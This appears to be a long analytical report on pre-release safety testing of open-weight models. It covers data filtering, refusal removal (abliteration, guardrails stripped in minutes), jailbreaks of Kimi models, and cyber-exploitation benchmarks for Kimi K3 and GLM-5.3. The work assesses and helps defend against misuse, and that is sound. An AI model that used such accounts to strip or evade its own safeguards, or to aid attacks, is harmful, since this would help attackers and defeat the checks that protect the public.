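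These scores don't come entirely from knowledge in Evo 2, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. To check this, Wei and colleagues applied the same method to a Llama language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better on mutations and 77% better on virulence, so the Llama model still reached correlations of about 0.10 and 0.26. Evo 2 therefore contained useful information about the excluded viruses, but the probe could achieve a good part of each score without it. The virulence test also used few examples, all from one type of virus.

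Both teams showed that excluding data was not a secure barrier for Evo 2, but neither showed that the retrained model was dangerous. Scale AI, where several of the BioRiskEval researchers worked, describes the model's predictions as too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily today. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how the mutations rank. The unfiltered comparison model did about as badly, so the filter had little dangerous ability to prevent. A more capable genome model with the same kind of filter could be a greater concern.

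### Why filtering held better for text

The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of model were missing different kinds of information. The WMDP questions mostly ask for specific facts, such as the result of a particular experiment, which a model can't easily work out from general knowledge or from one another. Evo 2 was missing sequences, but all living things and the viruses that infect them share many DNA patterns. It could learn some of these patterns from the genomes its developers kept, and more from a few related viruses.

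The results with distant relatives fit this explanation. Evo 2 recovered slowly or not at all when the retraining data had less in common with the test viruses. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from the research so far that filters work better when they remove a whole field of science or engineering than when they remove a narrow topic within it. Removing only a narrow topic leaves more related material from which the model can learn what was removed.

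Attackers can also get data more easily for a genome model, because public databases hold viral sequences in a form it can use, whereas someone retraining a language model has to gather and sort suitable text. But O'Brien and colleagues gave their simulated adversary a ready-made collection and filtering still worked, so the availability of data can't explain why the experiments had different results, though it could matter more outside the laboratory.

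The numbers of steps, 50 and 10,000, are not directly comparable because the models, the size of each step and the definition of success all differed. O'Brien and colleagues could also compare their filtered models with an unfiltered but otherwise identical model, while Wei and colleagues had to compare Evo 2 with a protein model of a different design. Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2, nobody can say exactly how much of its ability the filter removed or how much the fine-tuning restored.

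### How to test a filtered model

A developer planning to release a filtered model should therefore also train an unfiltered twin, at a smaller size if necessary. The tester can then retrain the filtered model on the removed material and see how quickly it catches up with the twin. OpenAI did not make this comparison for gpt-oss. If the filtered model has not caught up when the budget runs out, the developer has learned only that recovery requires a larger budget. O'Brien and colleagues say their own tests give a lower bound on the worst case, since better attacks probably exist.

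The test should also include search tools and documents, because they let a user supply much of what the filter removed. Testers need to examine the hidden layers as well, because a model's predictions can understate what it has learned. The released Evo 2 model's predictions showed almost no knowledge of the effects of mutations in the excluded viruses, but testing its hidden layers with a probe revealed more, without any retraining of the model. Testers could check a language model similarly by altering its activations, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

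Finally, the developer needs to measure both how much ability returned and how dangerous that ability is. Evo 2 recovered to roughly the level of an unfiltered model but was still a poor tool for causing harm. A much stronger model could exceed a capability threshold after recovering only half of the ability it had lost.

### The objection from cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues say their method can be applied to other fields. But biology may be an unusually easy case, because a developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both rely on ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

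The gpt-oss tests support this objection, because the model's main weakness was in general agency, which a filter on security text wouldn't affect. A filter also can't remove information about previously unknown software flaws, because no training document describes them. A model finds these flaws by reading and testing code, which it can learn to do from harmless examples.

Filtering individual tokens might help with documents that mix useful and dangerous material, such as a security manual with one working attack in it. This could make a model less familiar with known attack techniques, though a user could often look them up. It would probably do much less to limit the model's ability to find new flaws. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford tested filtering in cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to keep documents about hacking, which served as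 examples of text outside its biology target.

The same problem is milder in biology. Black and colleagues warn that a genome model with little knowledge of viruses may also be less useful for designing vaccines. But in a general-purpose model, a developer can accept that loss more easily than a loss of programming ability. For now, filtering is a reasonable way to lower the worst-case risk in biology, but a developer who filters biology data still has to test the model's cyberattack capabilities as if nothing had been filtered.

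## Inkling and other 2026 releases: which developers test modified models

Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati (formerly of OpenAI), tested modified versions of its first model, Inkling, before releasing it on July 15, 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and audio. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion weights, followed on July 30. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company promoted Inkling as a model that businesses could customise and did not claim it was the strongest available.

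### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study. The internal evaluations measured Inkling's knowledge of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The company also tried a wide range of other harmful requests, some in 17 languages and paired with harmless look-alikes. It reports that Inkling performed similarly to other open-weight models.

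The outside organisations had early access to Inkling, and each tested a different area. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. Only FAR.AI's work bears directly on a worst-case estimate for weapons and cyberattacks. The company summarises the four results together, saying the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. A finding about safeguards adds little to a worst-case estimate.

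For the fine-tuning study, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its CBRN and cyber evaluations on them. It concluded that these helpful-only variants provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. It describes no experiment with volunteers, so "uplift" probably refers to the models' test scores.

### Published and missing scores

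Thinking Machines has published no scores for the helpful-only variants. The safety scores in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) measure only how the released models respond to harmful and harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, a test of refusals, Inkling scored 98.6%, but every model in the comparison scored at least 98.0%. Scores varied more on FORTRESS, which uses more adversarial requests. Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.

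OpenAI published scores for its fine-tuned gpt-oss while keeping the modified weights private. Thinking Machines could have done the same, which would have let outsiders check what it meant by "comparable".

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by Reflection AI, a competitor, supplies some of the missing numbers. It compares the company's own open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others, including the released version of Inkling. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, Inkling scored 55.5%, just behind Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 56.4% and was already available when Inkling came out. On SecureBio's test of getting past DNA screening, Inkling scored 31.2% and ranked tenth of the 13 models. These results support the claim that Inkling added little to what open models could already do. They also show how capable open models had already become, since human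 experts scored 21.1% on the same virology questions.

Reflection AI also gave the models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Only Beam, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more than 35.9% of them. The released Inkling therefore answered most of these requests before anyone removed its refusals. This may explain why Thinking Machines found that removing refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability". If the refusals were hiding little capability, removing them gives little indication of what an adversary could add through further training.

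### The adversary this test covers

According to its published description, Thinking Machines removed refusals but, unlike OpenAI, did not then train the model on biology or cyber tasks. In the model card, the company calls the results "refusal-suppressed variants" and says they were meant to estimate "latent capability", the ability already in the weights.

The test therefore covers someone who removes Inkling's refusals or downloads a copy with them already removed. It does not cover a group that collects specialist data and trains the model on it to improve at a dangerous task. The company says the study elicits "worst-case capabilities", but that claim is broader than this method can support.

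The omission might not have changed the result much, since such training had added little to gpt-oss. But Inkling is newer and has about eight times as many weights, so the gains could be different.

Thinking Machines also expects its customers to train Inkling further, and its fine-tuning service, Tinker, lets them do so on their own data. A test that only removes refusals doesn't cover further training, as in METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains a model and publishes the new weights.

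Inkling can also interpret images, which could make it more useful in a laboratory than the text-only gpt-oss. Thinking Machines says it considered whether image and audio input could make harmful capabilities easier to use, but it reports no separate finding.

### Why the company released Inkling

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on marginal risk. It argued that the release was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas, and defenders already had to deal with those models.

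The company accepts that matching existing models is not enough, because a release can put the same ability within reach of more people. Inkling-Small, for example, scores higher than Inkling on several general tests, including GPQA (89.5% against 87.2%), and its compressed version runs on one Nvidia B300 processor, while Inkling's needs four. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash, another open model of nearly the same size, was already available and scored 89.4% on GPQA, so Inkling-Small probably did little to widen access.

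Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines did not compare its model with a fixed danger threshold. A company that relies only on marginal risk can justify any release as long as a competitor has already published something equally dangerous. Thinking Machines recognises that this reasoning will not always be enough. It expects that as its models approach the frontier, the balance between capability, accessibility, ease of removing safeguards and society's readiness will shift, and says its safety approach must change too. Axios reports that the company is already training more powerful successors and may not release their weights.

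### Widening access in stages

For future models, Thinking Machines proposes to expand access in stages and use what it learns at each stage to decide whether to go further. It could start by letting a limited group use the model through an API. If the group includes people who defend computer systems, they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Anthropic similarly offered Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, to a small group of trusted organisations first.

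Monitored access for the general public would show how people try to misuse the model. It would probably miss the most careful adversaries, who could wait for the weights instead.

Hosted fine-tuning, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers, would let defenders build protective tools. For example, the winners of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Hosted fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary API access, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

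This stage could be especially useful for a worst-case estimate because the developer can see what further training adds. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer preparing for open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, since it wants to observe realistic misuse. It is hard to allow this while keeping strict guardrails on the service. A developer could do both by letting only vetted testers fine-tune without restrictions.

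Thinking Machines would also give vetted safety researchers direct access to the model's internals. Earlier research on model internals showed how shallow trained refusals are. The last stage is publishing the weights, but the company says a model need not reach it. The company also wants the process to move quickly, because what defenders learn from a model loses value as newer models appear.

Casper and colleagues discuss another intermediate option, in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest stays on the developer's server. Researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part of a large language model.

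Public access to Inkling did not follow these stages, since Thinking Machines published the weights and opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker at the same time. The company calls its proposal a high-level framework rather than a complete release standard. It has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish stop conditions later, and until it does, outsiders cannot tell what test result would lead it to keep a model's weights private.

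Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They suggest a wider safety margin than for closed models, based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could cope.

### How common such tests are

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warned that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add safeguards that only look good in evaluations.

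Since then, Thinking Machines has reported its test of Inkling, and the developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, have reported a related one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes manual tests of every release candidate, both in its normal form and in an "abliterated" form with refusals removed. The tests cover CBRN weapons, explosives, disinformation and other malicious uses, and are meant to check for dangerous capabilities independently of the model's willingness to answer. The results and a recommendation from the project's safety and security lead inform the decision on release. The project also gives early access to outside testers, including Spiez Laboratory, part of Switzerland's civil protection agency.

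Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its risk assessment of Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion weights. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But such a user could download a copy that an expert had modified. Meta calls fine-tuning a valuable direction and plans to explore it for later open models.

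Meta's testing of Muse Glimmer, a later open-weight model, is less clear. The model card hosted by NVIDIA lists scores on biology and chemistry tests, including 37.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 48.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, another copy of the card, also lists cyber and loss-of-control risks among the areas covered. These details do not show whether Meta tested a version without refusals.

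Reflection AI describes its own biology, chemistry and cyber tests of Beam in detail but does not mention testing a version with the refusals removed. The company may have tested one without reporting it.

| Model | Test of a modified version | Details |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Reported | Removed refusals, then trained on biology or cyber tasks; published scores |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | Reported | Removed refusals; published no scores for the variants |
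| Apertus 1.5 | Reported | Removed refusals; tested manually in five languages |
| Code World Model (Meta) | Not done | Meta explains the omission and plans to explore fine-tuning later |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Not reported | Detailed tests of the model with its refusals intact |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Unclear | Published biology and chemistry scores |

The table omits Mistral Large 4, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, though their developers may have run such tests. It also omits Moonshot's Kimi models, which outsiders tested, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company delayed releasing for a safety review.

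gpt-oss is therefore no longer the only open-weight model with a reported test of a modified version, although Thinking Machines itself places Inkling below the frontier. Among the models in the table, gpt-oss is still the only one whose developer reports having trained it to be better at dangerous tasks.

The developers also assumed different adversaries. OpenAI described an expert group with a seven-figure computing budget, Meta assumed someone without expertise in developing language models, and Thinking Machines did not specify the adversary's skills or budget. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that current testing lacks a systematic way to describe such adversaries. Two developers can therefore both report reassuring results after testing for very different threats.

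### What a test of the released model can miss

Meta's tests show how refusals can distort a comparison even when they aren't explicit. Of 40 hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Code World Model solved 10. But Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice instead of carrying out the steps, which may help explain why it solved none of the hard challenges. Meta acknowledges that a fuller evaluation would use malicious fine-tuning to draw out the missing behaviour.

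The same problem affects Reflection AI's assessment of Beam. The company rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four areas it assessed, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. This means that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. It does not mean that Beam knows little about dangerous biology, as its scores show:

| Test (scores in %) | Beam | Human expert reference | Best of the 13 models |
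|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5 | 33 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9 | 14 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52.0 | 21.1 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0 | 31 | 61.0 (Beam) |

Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. They had five hours and did no laboratory work. An expert scored the plans. The average was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, which accounts for most of the difference between the averages.

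The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial was too small to establish this and had no group working without a model. It provides weak evidence that Beam, as released, helps novices no more than Kimi K3 does.

The trial's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 may not hold once someone modifies the models. In Reflection AI's separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Some of the Beam group's lower score in the trial may therefore reflect refusals rather than less knowledge in the model. Repeating the trial with helpful-only versions of both models would show whether Beam is still less useful to a novice without its refusals.

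## Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3: tests by outsiders

When a developer doesn't publish a thorough risk assessment of an open-weight model, outsiders sometimes test it themselves. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four standards suited to open weights, since most existing practice was designed for closed models. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

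Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models, which outsiders have tested several times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cybersecurity and mathematics. Independent researchers published a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in 2026. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the much larger Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights.

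Outsiders have no stake in the release, but before the weights are public, they usually have to test a hosted model that they can't retrain. After the release, they can modify the model as an adversary would, but their findings come too late to prevent it.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that the safeguards of open-weight models are cheap to remove and that the models' capabilities are "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Guerra concludes that many capable actors could obtain a strong model that no longer refuses dangerous questions, but she doesn't say how much removing the refusals costs.

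According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in a test that took less than 10 minutes and no specialist hardware. The modified model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. The creator of the software the newspaper used said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

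Kimi K3 would take more equipment because it has 2.8 trillion weights, about 40 times as many as Llama 3.3. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would fill 1,400 gigabytes, which is the memory of about 18 processors, each of which could run gpt-oss-120b alone. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, they would cost $54 an hour. Retraining a model needs more memory than running it, so the real price would be higher, but a short job could still cost far less than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its adversary.

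Most users would not pay even this, because they can download a copy that someone else has modified. The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and they don't give the number of users, because one person can download many models.

Guerra thinks safeguards in a model might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Her team's strategy therefore also includes controls on the DNA and RNA an attacker would need, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace its source. These measures would still work after a developer published a model's weights, although an attacker with the model might get better at avoiding them.

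### Kimi's refusals

Jailbreaks may be enough to get harmful answers from a Kimi model without changing its weights. In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. The models also gave recommendations and further ideas without being asked. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work. Moonshot said that it was reviewing the findings and discussing them with Mindgard, and that it welcomed third-party tests.

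FAR.AI, which had also tested Inkling, found a similar weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A developer who measured only direct requests would have reported a nearly perfect refusal rate, but the model complied with up to 99.4% of requests once the researchers bypassed its safeguards.

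Neither result shows how useful the models' help is. Reflection AI's tests are still the best published evidence on K3's knowledge of biology, because the British and American institutes tested only K3's cyber abilities.

### How the two institutes tested Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two institutes published their assessment on July 23, so everyone else had an independent measurement before the release became irreversible, but Moonshot had only four days before its deadline to act on it.

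One of the two main tests in UK AISI / CAISI (2026) was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. Because the flaws are already identified, the test measures skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them. It records progress through several milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution).

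The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

The institutes compared K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. They did not give the US models' average on ExploitBench in their text, but Shen (2026) puts it at 76.2% in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

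| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 could score 32% without a single complete exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for earlier milestones. The difference between 32% and 76% therefore understates how far K3 was behind on the outcome that matters most to an attacker. But failing all 41 tasks doesn't mean K3 could never complete an exploit. If it had a 7% chance of success on each task, it would fail all 41 about one time in 20.

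On the network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts. If that attempt counts as 32 steps, the other nine reached step 15 on average, about halfway. The best closed models had completed it in six and seven of 10 attempts.

One success in 10 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. The gpt-oss results suggest that attempts often fail for the same reasons, in which case the attacker would need more attempts.

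The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end. Success in the simulation is therefore weaker evidence that K3 could attack a well-defended company, especially if success takes many attempts.

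### Which models K3 should be compared with

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure as much of their capability as possible, which is the right way to compare what the models can do. But the public can use those models only with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network.

K3 might be more useful than its US rivals to an attacker who can't get past their safeguards, despite its lower scores. Reports that K3 was "well behind" those rivals are accurate about capability, but capability alone doesn't determine which model would help an attacker more. That also depends on how reliably the closed models' safeguards work, which the joint assessment didn't measure.

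The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more informative about marginal risk, since an attacker could already download that model. K3 scored 8 percentage points higher on ExploitBench and got six steps further into the network on average. By these measures, publishing K3's weights would extend what open models could do in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Thinking Machines had argued that their own releases added little. The institutes did not recommend for or against Moonshot's release.

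### Why K3's score is a floor

The institutes tested K3 through a hosted service and did not retrain it. The hosting setup also limited them to a selection of their usual cyber tests. Someone with the weights could do everything the institutes did and more, so the scores are a lower bound on what the weights allow. With every test of this kind, it is uncertain how far the true worst case lies above that bound.

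Removing refusals would probably not have raised K3's cyber scores much, since the model was already attempting the tasks. An adversary would more likely gain from training K3 on security work or giving it better software for managing long attacks. Such training added almost nothing to gpt-oss but improved the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. K3's ability lies between the two, and the joint assessment doesn't show which of them it would resemble in its response to training.

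The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain K3's weakness. A model distilled from closed models that refuse to write exploits would see few examples of that work. An adversary might then be able to improve it quickly by supplying the missing examples. This is speculation, and the institutes gave no cause for K3's low scores. Training K3 on exploitation tasks and measuring how fast it improved would help settle the question.

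The institutes also placed K3 on a scale that combines results from many tests. Their method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, so that they can compare models that took different tests. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. The other models' positions come from tasks in several areas of cybersecurity, but K3's comes only from ExploitBench. Its position therefore has a wider margin of error, and it could be misleading if K3 is unusually weak at browser exploits compared with other cyber tasks.

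### What Moonshot did afterwards

Moonshot published K3's weights along with a technical report, whereas Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for a safety review. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. Companies that sell access to K3 may need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products built on it must carry its branding. These conditions protect Moonshot's business and don't apply to internal use, so they would not hinder someone who ran K3 privately.

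AISI had said that it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public. The two institutes updated their joint assessment on August 12, more than two weeks after the planned release date. The update still calls the results preliminary and includes no test of a retrained K3, so it does not show how much a capable adversary could add. Access to the weights would have allowed the institutes to test this.

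Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It is unclear from this explanation whether the joint assessment influenced the company.

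Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without these measures. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often, but it still did better than K3. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores. The test may also have been too easy to show the full effect, because the unrestricted version solved about nine in 10 tasks, which suggests that few of them were hard.

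This is some of the first evidence on filtering in cybersecurity, and it fits the worry that a developer can't remove much cyber ability from a model while keeping it good at programming. Moonshot's comparison also leaves out the retraining that a worst-case estimate would need. An adversary could easily find suitable training tasks, because security competitions publish their challenges and researchers publish details of old flaws.

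Moonshot's stated aim is also easy to meet, because the "absolute frontier" presumably includes closed models, and K3 was far behind those. A model could be much better at cyberattacks than every other open model and still meet this aim, even though its release would give attackers new capabilities.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers and governments preparing for open releases also want to know when open models will reach a given level of ability. AISI tries to measure this by finding the closed model that an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reported a lag of 4 to 7 months. Internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

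AISI's estimate rests on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). A technical person without security training could solve the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest call for more than 10 years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

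The second kind is simulated networks, including The Last Ones. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at cyberattacks even when new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on networks, and the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open models in general.

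The method is also coarse because it depends on when companies happened to release closed models. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 three months apart, so an open model that improves just enough to match the newer one appears to cut its lag by three months. This gap accounts for most of the difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag for GLM-5.2.

Open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. If closed models gain 10 points a month on some scale and open models are eight months behind, the difference is 80 points. If closed models speed up to 20 points a month and the lag falls to five months, the difference grows to 100. AISI notes that closed models had improved rapidly up to February 2026, so open models must have improved quickly too to shorten the lag. But AISI's figures are in months, so they can't show whether an attacker with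 an open model has become weaker or stronger relative to a defender with the best closed one.

The lag measures how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to look for weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put open models at that level between August and November 2026, but AISI warns against this kind of forecast because its results don't show whether open models will repeat those particular jumps.

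Kimi K3 shows why it is hard to judge how quickly open models are catching up. It came out only a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly better, yet it produced no complete exploits in a test where the leading US models averaged 20. Open models appeared to be catching up quickly on the network test but making no progress on code execution. A developer's choices can also change the pace, as Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro did.

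AISI probably overestimates the lag slightly, because it tested the open models without further training and didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals. The lag may therefore be shorter than four months for a patient, well-funded attacker who retrains an open model, though AISI's tests can't show by how much.

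Open models are also cheaper to run, which helps anyone who needs many attempts. At list prices, one attempt at The Last Ones with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. If K3 cost the same as GLM-5.2, the 22 attempts in the earlier example would cost about $1,000. But the extra attempts would help little if V4 Pro lacked a necessary skill and got stuck at the same step every time.

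## GLM-5.3: weights delayed for a safety review

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its safety assessments and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, as saying that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

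Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists an API and subscriptions from $18 a month among the ways to use the model at launch, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* gives the impression that only the partners could use it. Ordinary customers could probably use a hosted version with safeguards while the partners had a more permissive one. If so, Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights.

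Reports give different dates for the end of the delay. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report from August 29, says Z.ai had announced the release of the weights the evening before, which puts the release on August 28, exactly two weeks after the launch. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives August 25. noze may have used the date of an earlier upload, since Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, while the main model's were still due.

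### What Z.ai claimed at launch

Z.ai's main claim was that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to find a known flaw in a program's code and prove it is real by triggering an error. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai put Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, and noted that nobody had independently verified the results. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists the 83.8% under Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model.

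GLM-5.3 made one attempt at each task, with no time limit. It ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the highest reasoning setting. Z.ai removed the record of past changes to the code and blocked all but a few essential websites so that the model couldn't look up the fix. The lead of 0.7 percentage points is about 11 tasks, which is within the chance variation of a single run, so the two models are better described as level.

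CyberGym scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. Z.ai reports 77.2% for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, but *CyberFactory* (2026) reports 43.3% with a limit of one hour per task.

GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws that the British and American institutes had used on Kimi K3, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 completed 105 of ExploitGym's 869 attack-building tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

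Z.ai adjusted these hours for each model's usual speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so they differ from clock time. noze interprets this as giving every model the same number of tokens, but Z.ai's description seems to mean that a faster model could write more within the same budget. GLM-5.3 would then have had almost three times as many tokens as K3, which completed 36 and 70 tasks. That would be a fair comparison for an attacker who is short of time, but it would exaggerate the difference in skill.

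### What happened during the two weeks

Li Zixuan, who leads Z.ai, said the company had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities, according to IT之家. Z.ai also described three kinds of safeguard at launch: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals remain in a downloaded copy.

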